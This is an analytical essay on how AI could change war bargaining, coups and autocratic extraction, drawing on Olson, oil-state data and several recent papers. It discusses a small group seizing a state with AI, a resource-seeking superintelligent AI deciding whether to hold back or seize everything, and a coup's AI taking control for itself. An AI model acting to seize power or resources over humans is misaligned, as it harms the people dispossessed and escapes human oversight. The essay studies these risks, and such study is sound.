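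Better intelligence might make peace more likely, since AI can analyse satellite pictures and intercepted messages quickly. But in the model in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), improving one side's information makes peace more likely when both sides start out equally well informed, and can make it less likely when they don't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that smarter negotiators won't necessarily solve the problem, because each side still has a reason to bluff.

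Fighting with machines also hides how much a government is willing to lose, which is why Gartzke expected the government's opponents to attack civilians. Lindsay cites evidence that militants who face drone strikes tend to carry out more attacks on civilians.

### Promises and shifting power

Two governments can agree on who would win a war and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. The risk is greatest when one side is becoming stronger. Goldstein's example is Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

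Fast economic growth makes this problem worse. Two countries might be equally strong today, with 100 to divide now and 1,000 in ten years. A war today would destroy 20% of both amounts and give the winner the rest, so each side can expect 440 from fighting. But one country knows that its chance of winning will fall to 10% by the time the 1,000 arrives, when it could hope for at most 280 of that sum. Even if its rival gave it the whole 100 today, it would get no more than 380 in total, so it would rather fight now.

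Splitting the 1,100 equally would give each country 550, but the rising country can't commit to sharing the 1,000 that comes later. If the later amount were only 100, the other country would gain 80 from a war, and the rising country could prevent it by handing over most of today's 100. Explosive growth makes anything a country can offer today small compared with what is at stake later.

Concessions can also shift the balance of power. A small country might offer its neighbour a desert full of solar panels to avoid an invasion, but the neighbour could use the electricity to build more robots and then demand the rest of the country. Goldstein adds that sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous, since governments have a better chance of adjusting their deals to gradual changes.

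A government could promise not to abuse a large lead, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives two reasons others might not believe it. The gains from breaking the promise could be far larger than any penalty the government had accepted, and even a government with good intentions might change once it had overwhelming power.

Inspections could partly replace trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which considers a treaty to stop countries from racing to build superintelligence, notes that each side has little reason to cheat if the other would notice and respond. Governments dislike showing inspectors military secrets, but they could reduce the problem by training AI in separate data centres from those that run military systems. Inspectors would still need to find violations before the cheater gained a decisive lead. Trammell and Patel see some hope that AI will be unusually good at monitoring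 agreements and keeping commitments, but they call this hope tenuous.

A weak country could also make itself less worth invading. One idea in the debate about Barnett's argument was a dead man's switch that would automatically destroy resources if a stronger AI broke a deal. A country could similarly set its data centres and robots to destroy themselves if foreign troops crossed the border. If this raised war damage from 20% to 50%, an invader with a 90% chance of winning would expect to gain 45 instead of 72.

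An automatic switch is more believable than a president's promise to ruin his own country, but a false alarm could destroy the economy in peacetime. The switch would also be less of a deterrent to an invader who wanted the land and could quickly build new machines on it. A hostile neighbour that found out about the switch before it was ready would have a reason to invade at once.

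## A small group that takes over a state with AI

A group that wants a country's wealth can seize the government from within instead of invading from abroad. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could replace those people, which would let a much smaller group take power. The group's gain would depend mainly on how much it could take from the country each year.

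### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China, taxed people heavily and kept a lot of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the army of White Wolf, a roving bandit. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits, even though he took their money continuously, while the bandits robbed them and soon left.

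In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the American economist Mancur Olson used this case to explain why governments exist. He argued that a roving bandit takes everything he can, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and takes only part of what people produce, so they have a reason to work and save. He also gains by preventing murder and building roads, because both increase the income he can tax. Olson called this stake in what people produce an encompassing interest, and compared such a ruler to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water.

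McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. In the notation of Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, slightly simplified, the ruler maximises

surplus = *T* × *Y* − *G*

Here *T* is the tax rate, *Y* is the country's output and *G* is spending on public goods such as roads, courts and defence. Higher taxes reduce output because people work and invest less, so the ruler raises the tax rate only until a further increase would bring in no more money. He spends on public goods as long as each extra dollar brings back at least a dollar in tax. If he takes a third of all income, he stops when another dollar of spending would raise output by less than three dollars. He would not build a road that raised output by two dollars for each dollar it cost, even though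 the country would be better off with it.

A majority of voters that taxes everyone for its own benefit also earns wages and profits, so it loses more than an autocrat does when output falls. McGuire and Olson prove that such a majority takes less than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of the country's income, it takes nothing for itself.

The ruler has to expect to stay in power, however. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and pays 8 a year in tax, ignoring interest. A ruler who expects to last five years will collect only 40 from it, so he does better to seize and sell it. One who expects to last twenty years will collect 160, so he does better to leave it alone. Olson added that no court can hold an absolute ruler to his promises, so people invest less even when he behaves well. He thought fast growth under a dictator rarely outlasts one or two rulers.

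### Armies that sacked cities

*Enemy Through the Gates* (Smith and Gray, 2025, *Journal of Historical Political Economy*) tests Olson's idea on cities that conquerors plundered or destroyed in Europe and Asia between the years 1 and 1799, including Rome, which the Visigoths sacked in 410, and Baghdad, which the Mongols destroyed in 1258. If Olson was right, conquerors who moved around should have plundered more than those who settled.

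Smith and Gray found that more mobile armies plundered more, but that the mobility of the ruler and his faction did not predict plunder. They explain this by a conflict of interest among the conquerors. A ruler who meant to stay wanted a productive city, while powerful men under him could move on and preferred to take their share at once. Another possible explanation is that mobile armies reached more cities that they had no hope of holding.

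If Smith and Gray's explanation is right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove one cause of plunder, because machines that follow orders would not loot for themselves. Whether the inhabitants were plundered would then depend more on the ruler's own plans. The change would protect them only if the ruler had a reason to keep them productive.

### When machines do the producing

How much a ruler takes depends on how strongly output falls when taxes rise. Suppose that output is 100(1 − *et*), where *t* is the tax rate and *e* measures the strength of this effect. The ruler's revenue is

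*R* = 100*t*(1 − *et*)

This is highest when *t* = 1/(2*e*), or at 100% if the formula gives a higher rate than that.

| *e* | Best tax rate for the ruler | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

When *e* is 1, the ruler leaves people half of what they produce because taking more would lower his own revenue. Once *e* falls to 0.5, he no longer has that reason to leave them anything. At 0.2 he collects 80, more than three times as much as when *e* was 1. These changes don't require full automation, because output in the last row still falls by a fifth when the ruler takes everything.

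AI could lower *e* by reducing labour's share of income, since machines don't work less when taxes go up. But the machines' owners may stop buying new ones. If the ruler takes everything, he has to replace worn-out machines himself or have state-owned machines build more. If replacements cost 10 a year, he keeps 70 of the 80.

Such a ruler would still have an encompassing interest, but in the machines rather than the people. Because he received all of the output, he would pay for any power station that brought in more than it cost, while an ordinary autocrat who took a third of the output would pay for one only if it brought in more than three times its cost. But the ruler with the machines would have no financial reason to pay for schools or hospitals if educated and healthy people didn't produce any more for him.

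Selfish majorities would become more dangerous too. In this example, when *e* is 1, a majority takes nothing from the minority if it earns at least half of the country's income. When *e* is 0.2, it takes nothing only if it earns at least five-sixths. This weakens McGuire and Olson's economic reason for expecting a majority to take less than a dictator.

Local self-government might not help either. Azfar and McGuire consider an autocrat who lets a province elect its own government that can tax and spend. They find that even a local government that cared only about its citizens would do nothing, because the autocrat already taxes them so heavily that any further tax would harm them more than the services it funded would help.

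### The intelligence curse

Rulers of oil states already receive much of their income without needing most of their people to work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to put governments and companies everywhere in a similar position. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have little financial reason to educate its citizens.

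They think AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil production still needs some workers, and oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries. AI could replace workers throughout the economy and wouldn't run out. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might also fall behind one that didn't.

Their comparison relies on research into the "resource curse". Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe hundreds of books and articles on it. Many of them claim that oil makes a state more likely to have an autocratic government, a weak bureaucracy, civil conflict and slow growth.

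Oil states nevertheless treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat throughout. Both men had come to power in the 1970s by overthrowing a relative. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on what happened to young children in the two countries:

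| | Deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Rulers who face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did, spend money on public services to keep the population on their side. *The Intelligence Curse* gives reasons to doubt that the threat of revolt would secure such spending in a state run with AI. Surveillance could detect most threats early, cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising, and a ruler can always withdraw concessions.

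Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. But the country was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it discovered oil. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is reassuring about democracies that become rich through AI, but much less so about a country where a small group has just seized power, because the group would probably have disabled the kind of institutions that protected Norway.

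*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with the Congo, but a LessWrong commenter objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison because both had autocrats and similar resource income. But two countries are still too few to settle the question, and Oman started with fewer deaths.

### How much oil money rulers take

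Statistics on bank deposits give a more direct idea of what rulers keep for themselves. *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017) uses confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The data show how much money residents of each country held in 17 financial centres known for secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, each quarter from 1977 to 2010.

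Most individual rulers can't control the world oil price, so Andersen and colleagues looked at what happened to these deposits when it changed. They compared oil-rich countries with countries that had a similar political system but little oil. When the oil price doubled, deposits belonging to oil-rich autocracies rose by 22%, an increase equal to almost 1.5% of their yearly output. Output itself rose by about 10%, so around 15% of the windfall ended up in secret accounts. They found no such effect in oil-rich countries that weren't autocracies.

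The statistics don't include the account holders' names, and some holders could be businessmen avoiding tax. But deposits from autocracies also began to rise a few quarters before elections, especially in countries that produced a lot of oil. We would expect this if members of the regime were afraid of losing office. Commodities that governments don't usually control had no similar effect on deposits, so ordinary exporters probably don't explain the result.

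Rulers and their associates may take more than 15%, because the main estimate leaves out accounts held through companies in other tax havens, and the data don't cover houses, yachts or money spent at home. Sani Abacha, who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998, stole between $2 billion and $4 billion and hid it in at least twelve countries and territories.

Most of the windfall didn't appear in these accounts. Some of it presumably paid for public services, and some for the soldiers, officials and supporters who kept the ruler in office. If AI replaced such people, he could keep more of the money. He would also need to control the income from AI. Many governments receive oil money directly, because national oil companies control about three-quarters of the world's oil production. Today's leading AI companies are private, so a group that seized a government would still have to tax them or take them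 over.

### Why a powerful AI might hold back

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that is far more capable than any person, seeks resources and doesn't care about human welfare. The AI trades with people if they are able and willing to punish it for stealing. Thompson then asks what could restrain it if they aren't.

One answer is competition. If several such AIs each control a territory, people can flee from one that takes too much. Another is a stake in future output. If there is nowhere to flee, people who have lost everything will still produce less afterwards, so the AI may prefer to tax them. In both cases it takes a moderate amount every year if

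*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If the group takes everything once, it gets *S* that year and can take *s* in each later year. *T* is now the amount it takes each year if it holds back. Its patience, *δ*, is the value it puts today on receiving 1 next year. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 30, the group holds back when *δ* is at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

Thompson's last restraint works even if the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on and promise to produce more if the AI pays them in advance. The AI can't steal the extra output because it doesn't exist yet. It agrees to pay if trade, even after the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people. For example, if trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 40, paying in advance makes sense as long as the AI values a later 50 at 40 or more today.

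All three restraints depend on the AI having a use for something that people produce. Thompson argues that it would, even if it could do every job better than people. For example, making zinc would use computing power that the AI could spend on harder problems, so it would leave the zinc to people. The argument holds while computing power is scarce. If the AI can build another machine that makes zinc for less than it costs to feed a person, it has no reason to buy zinc from people at a price they could live on.

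The formula shows the same problem. If machines kept producing after the theft, so that *s* rose from 10 to 25, the AI would hold back from taking everything only if *δ* were at least 0.93. If *s* reached 30, it would always take everything, because doing so would no longer reduce what it could collect later.

Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI wouldn't need what people produce, but says it would have little reason to steal. It might still do great harm by accident, for example through pollution, and he suggests people could pay it to stop. But they would need to own something it wanted, and it might want their land even if it had no use for their work.

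### Whether the same restraints work on people

A small group of human rulers would be weaker than the AI in Thompson's model, and foreign governments could punish them. They might also care about their compatriots. But Thompson's three restraints may have less effect on these rulers than on an AI.

Emigration hurts rulers only if they need the people who leave, as East Germany needed its workers. A government whose income came from automated factories might be glad to have fewer people to feed, and other countries with similar factories would have little economic reason to admit those who left. Owners of movable property can make a stronger threat to leave. Olson notes that they often move their capital from dictatorships to stable democracies, even for modest returns. Engineers might also leave, and an AI company could move its software abroad or sign its next data centre contract in another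 country, though land, power stations and existing data centres would stay.

A stake in future output restrains rulers only if they expect to be there to enjoy it. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Human rulers grow old and can be overthrown. Olson thought hereditary monarchies survived partly because a king who cared about his heirs took a longer view, and partly because people knew who would rule next.

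AI might help rulers stay in power, but this wouldn't necessarily make them gentler. CORE Econ's *Modelling a self-interested political elite*, a chapter from a free economics textbook, describes a dictator who spends $5 million a year on basic services and keeps the rest of the taxes. He would last ten years on average if he took nothing for himself. Each extra $10.5 million a year that he takes shortens his expected time in office by a year. His best choice is to collect $57.5 million a year and expect to last five years:

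(57.5 − 5) × 5 = $262.5 million

If AI surveillance halves the effect of taxes on his time in office, he can take an extra $21 million a year for each year in office he gives up. His best choice is then to take $105 million a year for himself, twice as much as before. His total rises to $525 million, but he still expects to last only five years because he uses all of the extra security to take more.

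Protection against rivals in his own circle could have the opposite effect. The dictator in the textbook faces a 10% chance each year of losing power for reasons unrelated to taxes, such as an ambitious general. If AI reduced that risk, he could expect to rule for longer and would have more reason to protect his sources of future income. As in Thompson's model, this would help ordinary people only if some of that income came from them.

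People can also refuse to produce more than they need, but rulers can respond with force, as Leopold did in the Congo. In his model of payment in advance, Thompson lets the AI trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but not force them to work. Rulers with enough machines wouldn't need forced labour, but a refusal to work wouldn't harm them either.

### Sharing the takings

A ruling group with several members may behave worse than a single ruler. Olson argues that a ruler or interest group keeps taking more until the damage to national income is large compared with its own share of that income. Suppose the government takes half of national income and five rulers split it equally, so each receives 10% of national income. If one of them can secretly take an extra dollar, he gains as long as this reduces national income by less than ten dollars. A single ruler who took half would stop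 when the loss reached two dollars for each extra dollar taken.

The members could agree to restrain one another, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement. Each might also fear that the others would use the group's AI to get rid of him. A purge would give the winner a larger share, but each member would have to weigh that gain by his chance of surviving. If the five were equally likely to end up as the sole ruler, each would still expect only a fifth of the takings on average, and would have a four in five chance of losing everything.

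The group might not keep control either. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it to carry out the takeover and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it might end up controlling the country instead of them.

### What the winners stand to lose

The leaders of a failed coup can lose their property, freedom or lives, and those who succeed are still in danger. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled for more than two decades when a revolt overthrew him in 1989, and soldiers shot him and his wife.

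Rulers can send money abroad so that they keep it if they lose power, and the deposits before elections suggest they do. But this works only while banks and courts in other countries protect the money. A group that had made enemies of those countries would have to keep most of its wealth at home, and would lose that wealth if it lost power.

People who are already very rich have more to lose and less use for what they could win. Suppose an AI investor with $20 billion and an army officer with $200,000 each value every tenfold increase in wealth equally, so going from $1 million to $10 million is worth as much to them as going from $1 billion to $10 billion.

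| | Wealth now | If the coup succeeds | If it fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | $20 billion | $2 trillion | $20,000 | 75% |
| Officer | $200,000 | $2 billion | $20,000 | 20% |

The investor would gain about a thousand times as much money as the officer but would need much better odds. The risk of prison or death would raise both percentages.

This comparison assumes that the investor keeps his fortune if he does nothing. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else will seize the state and leave him with $20,000, his own attempt needs only a 37.5% chance of success to be worthwhile. Fear of a rival's coup could therefore motivate people who have little use for more money.

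Extra money would be worth little to rulers who were already very rich, and this could also benefit everyone else after a coup. If AI made the country ten times richer, the rulers could give the rest of the population twice its old income and still keep four-fifths of the total. Giving up the other fifth would barely reduce their satisfaction if they cared mainly about what they could buy.

### Rulers who want power more

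Many rulers care about things other than personal wealth. Olson thought that most of what autocrats cost their countries came from their appetite for military power, prestige and more territory, and only a small part from palaces and luxuries. Soviet leaders spent a large part of the country's output on such aims. A group that took 80 and spent 60 on weapons to stay in power would have only 20 left, and part of that might be income its members would have had without the coup.

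Rulers may even accept less revenue to keep other people weak. In *Political Economy Lecture 2*, Acemoglu (2026) gives three reasons why an elite might tax the middle class: to raise money, to secure its own power, or to hold down the price of an input both groups use, such as labour, by making it less profitable for the middle class to employ people. With AI, the scarce input could be computing power instead of labour, and a ruling group might tax other users heavily to get more of it cheaply for itself.

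A ruler who wants security may set taxes above the rate that raises the most money. In the tax example with *e* at 1, raising the tax from 50% to 80% cuts output from 50 to 20 and his revenue from 25 to 16. But it also leaves everyone else with 4 instead of 25, so they have much less to spend on opposing him.
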